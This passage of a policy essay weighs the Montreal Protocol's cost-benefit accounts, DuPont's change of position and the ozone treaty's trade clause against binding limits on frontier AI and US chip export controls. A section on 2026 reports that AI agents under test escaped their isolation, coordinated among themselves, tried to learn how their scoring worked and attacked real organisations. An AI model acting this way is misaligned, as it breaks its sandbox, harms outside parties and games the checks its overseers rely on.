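The costs were low partly because companies had been using CFCs carelessly. Early on, the EPA estimated that users could quickly eliminate at least 30 percent of their use of ozone-depleting chemicals for less than 15 cents a kilogram. Industry itself put the cost of a freeze at about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s.

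Moore called his benefits a lower bound because he had left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and damage to crops. They were a lower bound only if EPA's projections were right, and his death counts were more precise than the science justified. The cabinet's background paper, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), lists the problems. Measured ozone above 35 kilometres exceeded the models' figures by as much as 30 to 50 percent. Data from dozens of ground stations showed no trend since 1960. Satellite data showed a decline, but a drifting sensor, a volcanic eruption or El Niño might have explained it.

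The estimated benefits were 100 times the costs, so these doubts did not have to be resolved first. If Moore's benefits were ten times too high and his costs three times too low, the controls would still have returned more than three dollars for each dollar spent. Later estimates of the deaths avoided have varied a good deal, but the benefits still far exceed the costs. EPA's 1988 estimate for its strictest option was 3.7 million deaths avoided, more than three times Moore's total. According to the National Security Archive, the agency has since estimated that the treaty prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

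### Would the United States have gained by acting alone?

EPA also worked out what the United States would gain if it made the Montreal cuts and no other country did. The table gives its estimates for Americans through 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| International freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| Terms close to the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
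| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The economist Scott Barrett used this comparison in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reproduces it. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* concludes that even unilateral action was well justified for the United States. In Olson's terms, the country was a privileged group by itself, at least for partial repair of the ozone layer. Acting alone, it would have paid $21 billion to gain well over $1 trillion, even though every other country would have benefited for free.

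Other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans and cost the United States nothing extra. The American interest therefore lay more in getting everyone else to cut too than in deciding whether to cut.

The EPA cost estimates used here are the agency's optimistic ones, which assume that companies adopt new methods quickly. Under its pessimistic assumptions, the cost of the strictest option rises from $24 billion to $65 billion. The case for acting alone would still hold with a similar increase in costs.

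Reagan did not have this table in June 1987. EPA published it in August 1988, nearly a year after the treaty, and included the American-only case purely for comparison. The paper his economists prepared for the 18 June meeting was less favourable to acting alone. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987) argued that the United States could not protect the ozone layer by itself, and that unilateral controls "would only disadvantage U.S. consumers" and make industry less competitive while foreign producers got a free ride. If EPA's later figures are even roughly right, unilateral controls would also have brought benefits. But officials who believed the economists had a strong reason to want a treaty, and they had already learned from the aerosol ban that other countries' emissions could replace American ones.

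If cutting CFCs was in each rich country's own interest, the treaty itself may have done little at first. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, tested this idea on countries' cuts in the late 1980s. They reasoned that if governments acted purely in their own interest, richer countries would cut more because they would pay more for the same protection. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. They concluded that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The same method did not fit a European agreement on sulphur, which they thought was because sulphur falls more heavily on some places than on others.

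The emissions data are a serious weakness in this argument. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that most of the figures were imputed rather than reported, and that they overstated the cuts. The imputation itself seems to have produced some of the link with income. When he repeated the analysis with data governments had reported to UNEP, the link did not hold.

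In a 2009 reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler defended the original data as the information policymakers had at the time. That defence is reasonable for what governments believed about one another, but less convincing for their own cuts, which they presumably knew more about than an outside database could show. EPA's figures are better evidence than this dispute that the United States could have gained by acting alone, but they don't show whether France or Japan could have.

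The United States refused binding limits on greenhouse gases, even though climate change was a similar problem to ozone depletion. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any greenhouse gas treaty that would hurt the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries over the same period. Sunstein attributes the difference to expected costs and benefits. Prominent forecasts in the 1990s put the worst climate damage outside the United States, while the Kyoto Protocol would have cost it more than any other country. Europe and the United States had nearly swapped positions since the ozone talks, so a general American attitude toward treaties can't explain both outcomes.

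Not everyone accepts such a simple explanation. In responses published with Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw doubted that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and suggested that governments also act for other reasons. Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan thought Americans might be more willing to pay for climate policy as insurance against a catastrophe than as an investment with an expected return. Their suggestion is particularly relevant to AI.

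### How much a future life counts

The costs of controlling CFCs began at once, but most of the benefits would go to people who were children or not yet born. The estimated value of the limits therefore depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed.

EPA valued a life at $3 million and discounted future benefits at 2 percent a year, so a death avoided 80 years in the future counted for about $615,000. At 6 percent, it would count for about $28,000. EPA found that the discount rate affected its results more than any other assumption. Even at 6 percent, the benefits of avoiding cancer deaths alone exceeded the costs of a Montreal-style treaty by about 12 to 1.

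In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, DeCanio (2003) argues that officials recognised they were making an ethical choice as well as a technical one. They adopted a principle of intergenerational neutrality, which means roughly that being born later does not make a person's interests count for less. He writes that, on that principle, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. In their notes for the meeting with Reagan, the economists were more even-handed, warning against both subjecting later generations to needless risks and leaving them a weaker economy.

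EPA's test at a 6 percent discount rate suggests that weighing generations equally affected how much the treaty's benefits exceeded its costs, but not whether they did. A president who cared much less about people born in 2060 should still have wanted the treaty.

### Why DuPont accepted limits

The national gain did not guarantee the companies' support, since they would bear the costs first. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced in 1986 that it would support international rules to cap the growth of emissions. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* says the announcement destroyed the industry's united front. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

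Scholars give different reasons for DuPont's change of position. Sunstein writes that American industry shifted "apparently as a result of significant progress in producing safe substitutes". Falkner puts more weight on the growing scientific evidence, though he reports that many observers suspected DuPont of using the treaty to create a market for new chemicals it was best placed to make.

DuPont probably did not have a substitute ready. It had spent about $70 million on research in the late 1970s but did not revive the programme until 1986. In the spring of 1987 it still expected substitutes to take five or six years to reach the market and to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The cabinet's background paper called ten years likely, because toxicity tests alone would take three or four.

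EPA's panel on substitutes had found that they were too expensive to have a market without regulation, so limits could make DuPont's research much more valuable. For most uses, the chemical was a very small part of the finished product's price, so customers could absorb the increase. Substitutes help explain why DuPont could accept limits, but they are a weaker explanation for why it stopped fighting them in 1986, when the scientific evidence against its products was growing and EPA might soon regulate American firms anyway.

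Limits could also make CFCs themselves more profitable. EPA calculated that scarcity would push up CFC prices and transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers to others by 2000. If the government handed out production quotas, the money would go to the producers. EPA worried that they might then delay substitutes to keep collecting it. Nobody seems to have shown that DuPont was counting on this, but the treaty could benefit a CFC producer as well as impose costs on it.

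Once the treaty existed, DuPont invested in alternatives, spending over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 nobody expected commercial quantities of HFC-134a, a leading substitute, before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start production by the end of 1990. Sunstein notes that the treaty cost even less than EPA had predicted, because of such innovation.

### The same accounts for AI

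In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat AI safety as a public good that markets may under-provide, because a company pays for its own precautions but cannot capture all the benefit. They also suggest that great powers may behave as a privileged group, setting standards that mainly serve themselves but also protect others.

That possibility depends on the sums. No American agency seems to have published an estimate of what binding limits on frontier AI would be worth to the country. One reason is procedural. EPA prepared its analysis because a Reagan-era executive order required one for every major rule, and no agency is proposing a rule that would cap frontier AI. But no order compelled Moore to write his page, and an economist in the White House could attempt a similar one now. It would need at least these entries:

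| Entry | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | Deaths that EPA could project from emissions | Possible catastrophes whose probability experts dispute |
| Output forgone | Small, since users could recycle or switch | Small for audits, potentially very large for a ceiling on capability |
| Lead lost if others stay out | Some sales to foreign producers | Commercial and military advantage, chiefly over China |
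| Substitute product | Years away and several times the price | No equally capable safe design |

The harm is the hardest to estimate. The ozone models disagreed with some measurements, but they all predicted similar ozone losses for a given amount of CFCs. No accepted model predicts the number of deaths from a given amount of compute. An analyst can still ask how much a limit would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. At EPA's $3 million a life, unadjusted for forty years of inflation, a catastrophe that killed a million Americans would cost $3 trillion, so a rule that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth $30 billion. People who disagree about the probability could still agree on how large a reduction would justify the limit.

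Binding limits on AI would be close to the insurance that Orszag and Dinan had in mind. Discounting matters less for them than it did for ozone, because if the danger could arrive within ten years, a high discount rate does not greatly reduce the present value of avoiding it.

How much output is lost depends on the rule. Requiring an audit before release costs money and perhaps delays the release by some weeks. A ceiling on capability would deny people the medicines, software and other products that a stronger model might have produced, and nobody knows what those are worth. EPA did not count consumers' higher payments to CFC producers as a cost to the country, because the money only changed hands. Similarly, the national loss from a limit on AI should be measured by how much worse off everybody is after customers have spent their money on something else, not by the revenue that American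 AI companies lose.

Without a substitute, this cost has no upper bound. In the worst case, a refrigerator maker paid five times as much for a minor ingredient, but a company barred from building a more capable model has no equivalent to buy. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety work and capability are linked. Some safety measures require advanced systems, and some also make systems more capable, so a strict limit could also block some of the work that makes AI safer.

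### The lead as one entry

Trump's officials tend to treat the American lead as the purpose of policy. In the accounts it is one term among several, though possibly a large one. Let A be the harm avoided if China accepts the same limit and complies, and B the smaller harm avoided if the United States restrains itself alone. L is the value of the lead it would then lose, F the output forgone, and q the probability that China complies. The expected value of the limit to the United States is

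V = q × A + (1 − q) × (B − L) − F

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 50, B is 10, L is 60 and F is 15. The limit is then worth having if the chance of Chinese compliance is above 65 percent. That threshold would fall to 12.5 percent if L, the value of the lead, were zero, and rise to about 94 percent if L were 500.

A very valuable lead thus calls for strict verification, but L drops out of the sum if both countries keep the limit. However, if the limit would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead, some of the lead's value belongs in F. An official who thinks the country is about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage will set F very high, and would probably reject even a perfectly verified treaty.

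For CFCs, L was close to zero and B was far larger than F, so on EPA's figures the United States gained even if q was zero. An official estimate for AI would be most useful if it showed whether B exceeds L and F combined. If it does, domestic rules would benefit the United States on their own, and American diplomats could treat foreign participation as an additional gain.

### What 2026 added to the accounts

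In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

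These intrusions should raise an estimate of A, although they did far less damage than an engineered pandemic would and give no direct way to calculate the odds of one. Before they happened, an official could reasonably have regarded agents that break out of a test and attack a stranger's computers as a laboratory curiosity.

They should raise B even more. The agents belonged to American companies, and a lead over China did not protect against them. As long as American developers are at the frontier, American rules can cover much of the danger, whatever other countries do. In the invented example, if B rises from 10 to 40, the United States needs a 50 percent chance of Chinese compliance instead of 65 percent.

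The incidents are partly an argument for domestic rules, but they also give the United States a reason to care how carefully foreign companies test their models. If two of the leading developers could not keep their agents inside a test, developers elsewhere will probably have similar failures, and an agent running in Hangzhou can reach a computer in Ohio as easily as one running in San Francisco.

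The companies also changed their positions. Employees had added their support in a letter in July. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to a summary by the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

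Companies know more than outsiders about how their models behave, so their alarm is useful evidence about the harm. It is weaker evidence about the cost of limits, because admitting evaluators costs them much less than delaying a model, and Anthropic left the slower pace to be agreed with others. The employees' alarm may be better evidence in one respect, since many of them would lose money if their employers grew more slowly, but they cannot commit those employers to anything.

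### Has AI found its DuPont?

As in 1986, a leading producer has broken with an industry that mostly resisted regulation. It did so as evidence of harm grew, and critics suspect it of wanting rules that favour itself. The suspicion is plausible in both cases. A company that has already invested heavily in safety would gain if the law required its competitors to catch up, much as DuPont stood to gain from a rule that made customers buy new chemicals.

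DuPont supported an international limit because a purely American one would have left it at a disadvantage abroad, whereas OpenAI asked for national rules, which would bind its American competitors but not its Chinese ones. OpenAI may expect complying with such rules to cost little, or it may worry more about Anthropic and Google than about DeepSeek. Either way, it is not yet pressing for a treaty. Amodei's essay comes closer because his plan includes global cooperation, but that is the part no company can carry out.

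DuPont also made many things besides CFCs, and it could hope to sell the replacement to the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for their business, and neither has a safer, equally capable product that a law would create a market for. If one of them developed such a product, its interest in binding limits would become much more like DuPont's. Its research spending would be a better sign of this change than its public statements.

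Even cooperation on safety is harder for AI companies than it was for CFC producers. Thirteen of those producers pooled their testing of substitutes after the Montreal Protocol, but AI companies already face antitrust suits over alleged coordination.

In 1986 DuPont accepted a cap on growth, and Moore's figures suggest that most of the benefit lay in stopping growth. The same may be true of AI, if the worst dangers come from systems more capable than today's. But a CFC producer under a freeze could keep selling as much as it had the year before, probably at a higher price. Investors in AI companies are paying for models that do not exist yet, so a freeze could be the most expensive step for them, even though it was the cheapest for the chemical industry.

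## The means to move other governments

According to EPA figures, well over half of the benefit to Americans of a CFC treaty depended on other countries' cuts. The United States could not order those cuts, and in 1986 most of the governments that mattered opposed them. American diplomats spent the next year winning those governments over with treaty drafts, lobbying and the threat of lost trade. The United States has some of the same means of influencing other governments on AI, and some stronger ones, but it has mainly used them to hold China back.

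### Drafting the treaty first

UNEP had invited governments to send proposals before the talks opened in December 1986. The papers attached to Benedick's briefing show that the State Department already had draft wording for the treaty's main paragraphs by late November. Militello reports that the draft contained a freeze, illustrative cuts of 20, 50 and 90 percent, and limits on trade with countries outside the treaty. The Americans left the dates open and said they were willing to negotiate the size of the cuts.

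The early draft helped displace a European plan. In late 1984 the European Community had proposed that countries stop adding CFC production capacity. Under that rule, a factory running at two-thirds of capacity could still raise its output by half. The United States and its partners in the Toronto Group objected that this would cut emissions too little and fix each producer's share of the market. By May 1987 the chairman's text followed the American structure, and State Department officials reported that most governments accepted it as a useful basis. The remaining arguments were mostly about percentages, dates and voting.

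American embassies had been arguing for controls since before the first round. Suzanne Butcher, a State Department official, wrote their instructions well in advance, and ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, credits this with strengthening the delegation's position. According to Militello, the diplomats presented the science, described American companies as acting responsibly, and argued that doing nothing would cost more than controls. The State Department also persuaded American environmental groups to get their European and Japanese counterparts to lobby their governments. In June 1987, at Reagan's suggestion, the leaders of the seven big industrial democracies recognised ozone depletion as a common problem.

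Members of Congress also drafted bills to restrict trade with countries that refused to share the burden. Even if the bills never passed, a foreign government that rejected the treaty had to consider what Congress might do to its exports. The bills probably also let American diplomats bring up sanctions without making threats themselves.

It is hard to tell which of these efforts mattered most. Shultz gave the lobbying some credit, but he also thought the growing agreement about the danger owed much to research by NASA and NOAA, which other governments could accept without giving in to the United States.

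### What the other producers wanted

The United States and the European Community were the two main parties, according to the American deputy negotiator at Montreal, whose recollections ADST also holds. The Community had become the world's leading CFC producer after the American aerosol ban. Militello explains that France, Italy and Britain exported many goods containing CFCs, while American producers sold mostly at home. European companies also had a reason to let the talks fail, because American law might then impose new limits only on their American competitors.

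Benedick (2005) told the Senate that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had insisted that substitutes did not exist, cost too much or would not work. By the spring of 1987 these governments had changed their positions considerably.

| | Earlier position | Position by May 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | No new production capacity, but no cut | A freeze and an automatic 20 percent cut; a further 30 percent only if a majority voted for it |
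| Japan | Against the Toronto Group's 1985 plan for aerosol cuts and a capacity limit | Informally accepted the 20 percent cut; wanted a vote on the further 30 percent |
| Soviet Union | Against the same 1985 plan; wanted room for planned factories | Did not oppose the 20 percent cut; questioned the limits on halons |

Accounts of the Soviet position on the second cut differ. Militello lists the Soviet Union as an opponent, but the State Department's guidance from May 1987 describes it as leaning towards an automatic cut. The guidance is probably better evidence of what Soviet delegates were hinting at in Geneva, though those hints did not commit Moscow to anything.

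The head of UNEP, Mostafa Tolba, helped bring the sides together. A memo published by the National Security Archive describes how he gathered a small group of delegation heads in Geneva in April, from the United States, Canada, Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union, three Community countries and the European Commission. Their draft was not binding, but it gave governments a text to consider before the summer. In August a New Zealand atmospheric chemist predicted that the Europeans would accept a 50 percent cut with some compromises, according to Papers Past's *Protocol expected to help save ozone*.

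### What Washington gave up

The Americans also made several concessions. One was to give up credit for their 1978 aerosol ban, which made the required cuts harder for them. Suppose two countries each used 100 units of CFCs in the mid-1970s, and one banned aerosols and was down to 60 by 1986. To halve its 1986 use, that country must reach 30 by cutting CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. The other country, still using 100, only has to reach 50, and it can get most of the way by giving up spray cans.

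American officials had also stopped asking for a worldwide aerosol ban, which had been their position in the failed talks of 1983 to 1985. They feared that raising it again would invite proposals to divide the world market more equally, and the United States, as the largest consumer, had the most to lose from such proposals.

Developing countries used very little of the chemicals and did not want a treaty to hold them at that level. The Domestic Policy Council was prepared to let them increase their use for a limited time, until 2000 at the latest, while companies developed substitutes. The treaty gave them a ten-year delay. Because these countries used so little, even doubling their use would not add much to the world total. The concession also discouraged companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the agreement, where no limit would apply. A fund to help poorer countries switch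 away from the chemicals followed in 1990.

Another compromise was to limit both production and consumption. A limit on production alone would have hurt importing countries, because producers could have served their own customers first and charged everyone else more. A limit on consumption alone would have let producers keep making CFCs for export. Butcher recalled that under the combined system neither producers nor consumers would bear all the costs.

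In September 1987, the United States nearly upset the bargain at the last moment by proposing that every country producing at least a tenth of the world's CFCs should have to ratify the treaty before it took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported that several allies opposed this because it would have given Japan and the Soviet Union a veto. The demand fitted Reagan's instruction to insist on wide participation, but it could have delayed the cuts indefinitely. According to a State Department paper, the final treaty needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. Even the United States could not block it alone, because it consumed only about 30 percent.

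### Making it costly to stay out

Without trade restrictions, a country could have profited by refusing to sign. Its factories could have kept making cheap CFCs, and refrigerators that used them, and sold both to countries whose own production was shrinking. Companies might even have moved there. The extra CFCs would have undone some of the ozone protection that members were paying for, while the outsider still benefited from the rest.

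The treaty's trade clause took away most of this profit. Birdal, in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*, reports that members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Militello adds that members were to ban imports of goods containing the chemicals four years after the treaty took effect. Within five years, they would also consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. They agreed to discourage the sale of CFC technology to non-members, except for equipment that reduced emissions.

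An outsider would thus lose customers for its chemicals and refrigerators. If it imported its CFCs, as many developing countries did, it would also lose most of its suppliers, because the United States and the European Community together accounted for about three-quarters of world production and consumption.

Birdal uses a simple game to show how such a penalty changes a government's decision. Each country that joins produces a benefit of 2 for every country, but pays 3 to do so. If ten countries have joined and an eleventh joins too, it receives 22 and pays 3, which leaves it with 19. If it stays out, it receives 20 and pays nothing. It therefore does better by staying out, however many others join.

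Now suppose that the members impose a penalty of 2 on outsiders once enough countries have joined. The eleventh country still gets 19 by joining but only 18 by staying out, so it joins. The clause could bring in a reluctant government without making the treaty more valuable to it, as long as the penalty exceeded what the government expected to save by refusing.

Threats of trade sanctions often fail because the countries that impose them also lose trade. Birdal, following Barrett, argues that the ozone treaty's trade restrictions were credible because its members gained by imposing them. If a ban on imports stopped CFC production from moving abroad, members protected both their industries and the ozone layer. That gain reduces the free-rider problem that Gowa saw in enforcement.

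American officials also wanted the clause because they did not expect to be able to inspect factories. The State Department's guidance says that on-site inspections would have been expensive and probably ineffective across such large territories. Trade rules could keep the output of a secret plant off the world market, though they could not stop a country from making CFCs for its own use.

The clause could work only if most of the market was inside the treaty. If the Community had refused to join, other reluctant countries could have bought their chemicals from Europe and sold their refrigerators there. The Americans therefore had to win over the Europeans mainly through lobbying, compromise and the bills in Congress. Once the United States and the Community had both joined, the clause could put pressure on nearly every other country.

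After the Montreal conference, the State Department again turned to its embassies. *Cable State 319737* asked them to urge host governments to begin ratification at once because the timetable was tight.

### What Washington can withhold now

The nearest equivalent of the CFC market today is the supply of advanced computing. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, and the United States can restrict sales of these chips and of the machines that make them. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. It can restrict cloud services, through which companies rent chips in someone else's data centre, and limit access to American models. It can also open or close its large home market to foreign goods.

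Allied governments control part of this supply. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law firm article on Mondaq, interprets the United States' 2023 tightening of its rules on chipmaking equipment as an attempt to match restrictions in Japan and the Netherlands. Without matching restrictions, a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy an American machine may be able to buy a Japanese or Dutch one.

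Market access has played little part in AI policy so far. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that American and Chinese officials have agreed on a framework for tariff cuts covering $30 billion of trade and, separately, on better communication about AI risks. She does not describe the tariff cuts as conditional on limits on AI, whereas the American approach in 1987 was to make trade conditional on the environmental rule.

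### Four years of chip controls

The controls began on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restricted both China's purchases of advanced computing chips and its ability to make them. BIS said it was targeting chips critical for military advantage.

The first rules determined which chips to cover partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so a designer could reduce that speed to avoid the rules and keep much of the processing power. A year later, in October 2023, BIS began using performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size. Sellers of some chips just below the new limit had to notify the government before selling them. BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through intermediaries.

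In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI processors need. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also extended American control over goods made in other countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* reports that BIS added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers at the same time. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

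In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued two more rules. The first, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required chip factories and packaging companies to make more checks. They had to presume that an advanced processor was restricted and meant for a data centre unless they could show otherwise.

The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have rationed chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. A small group of close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought none. Countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced national caps on their purchases. The rule would also have required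 licences to export the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older controls and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also warned suppliers about data centres that trained models for Chinese companies. From December 2025, Trump let China buy an older Nvidia chip, the H200, though this still required a licence.

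### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. BIS had long advised that export law did not cover renting out computing power, because this was a service and the customer received no chip.

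The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

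Data centre operators also have duties. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that already has its chips must get a licence before it starts renting more than the limit to restricted customers. Existing arrangements need a licence within 90 days. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that suppliers who cannot learn who a centre's customers are must assume they are restricted. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it simply by paying an intermediary.

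Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for diversion, now need licences for advanced chips. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's may well resent. The Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This threat is the closest the chip controls come to the trade threats of 1987, but it would punish countries for helping China, not for refusing to control AI.

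As lawyers describe the rule, a Chinese company could apparently still rent several hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres, though training one large model that way would be hard. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

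The administration has loosened control over models. The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, and with it the licence requirement for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Apart from the rules on data centres, American companies now largely decide for themselves which foreign customers may use their models.

### Denial and reward

The trade clause and the chip controls both close a market to outsiders, but they give foreign governments very different reasons to change their behaviour.

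| | CFC trade clause | Chip controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Any country that stays out of the treaty | Companies based in China, wherever they operate |
| How to regain it | Accept the limits | No published safety commitment would do it |
| Limits on the United States | The same cuts | None |
| If the target finds a substitute | The treaty works better | The controls work less well |

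A government that refused the ozone treaty in 1988 could later join and trade freely with the other members. But if China required every frontier model to pass an independent safety test, its companies would still face the same restrictions on American chips. The controls therefore do not give China a reason to accept limits on AI, whatever else they achieve.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He expected the rule to protect America's lead in the AI race.

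The controls may still make the world somewhat safer. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips will probably take longer to build a dangerous system, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks. The controls also give the United States something to trade later, since an official who wanted a treaty could offer to relax four years of restrictions.

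China opposes the controls but has not refused to talk about safety. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that two ministries had objected to the November rule. Three days after the rule came out, Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each side could accept that sensible principle without giving up any capability it wanted, but a limit on frontier models would require more of them.

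### Chips in exchange for safety rules

A different policy would offer chips to countries that accepted safety rules and withhold them from the rest. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium that would similarly combine a reward, shared benefits, with a restriction, chip controls. A more modest version could keep today's licences but grant them more readily to countries that required independent tests of powerful models and reported accidents.

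The Diffusion Rule came fairly close to this in form. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that a company in a middle-tier country could obtain more than six times its country's ordinary allowance of chips if it won a special certification from BIS. To get it, the company had to improve its compliance and review its business with embargoed countries. These conditions were meant to keep chips away from China and had little to do with model safety. But the rule shows that American officials thought they could ration chips worldwide and attach conditions to them.

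It also shows why other governments might hesitate. A new administration stopped enforcing the rule after four months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies and allied governments had protested against it. A company that had spent those months preparing for certification would have gained nothing from that work. The CFC trade clause was more dependable because it was part of a treaty, which no single member could rewrite.

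Whether a country accepts the offer depends on how well it can manage without American chips. Let G be the value of its AI industry with those chips, H the value without them, and K the cost to it of the safety rules. It gains by accepting if

G − H > K

Suppose G is 100 and K is 20, which are invented numbers. A country with few chips of its own might have an H of 30, so it would gain 70 from American chips and give up 20. If its own chip industry raised H to 85, it would refuse, because American chips would add only 15, less than the 20 it would give up.

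Malaysia and Brazil are much closer to the first case than the second. Shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the government acted because it feared American restrictions, the threat worked quickly, but the government may also have had its own reasons for wanting the information. Such countries train few of the most capable models, but they host computers that others could use to train them.

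It is less clear how much an offer of chips would influence China. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own chips, and that those chips were probably "many years behind". Both statements suited the administration, which wanted to show that its controls were working and that the sales it had allowed did little harm. The H200 is an older chip, so the low orders may also mean that Chinese companies would rather rent better ones. If Patel is right about how much capacity they were using in Malaysia, American computing was still valuable to them. An offer of chips might therefore have some influence on Beijing now, but less as Chinese factories improve.

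In 1987 the United States wanted every country to find replacements for CFCs. Its chip controls also push Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's products, but each successful replacement leaves the United States with less to offer. The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow this substitution. Even if they do, China has good reason not to depend again on a supplier that has repeatedly cut it off.

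Open-weight models also weaken the offer. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the models and nobody can take them back. A government that refused safety rules could still use them in its hospitals and offices, which raises H. The government would need chips to run the models, and many more to train a better one. The offer would therefore keep most of its value for governments that want to compete at the frontier, but be worth less to those that just want good AI.

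A more basic problem is that rewarding a country with chips can increase the danger. Countries that joined the ozone treaty could sell refrigerators to Americans without harming the ozone layer, because they had cut their CFCs. Chips, however, let the buyer train a more capable model, and the seller cannot get them back if the buyer later breaks the safety rules. Rented computing would be a better reward, because the owner of the data centre can end the service. The November rule already requires suppliers to find out who a centre's customers are and how much computing they use. BIS could use the same system to allow more computing for customers that accepted outside tests, though this would require a very different policy towards China.

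The United States would probably also have to accept the rules itself. In December 1987 the State Department's *Cable State 382907* told embassies that EPA had proposed domestic regulations to carry out the Montreal Protocol. A government deciding whether to ratify could see that American factories would face the same cuts. On AI, American companies have signed only a voluntary accord. The Diffusion Rule would have set conditions for Indian and Polish companies without limiting the capabilities of American models.

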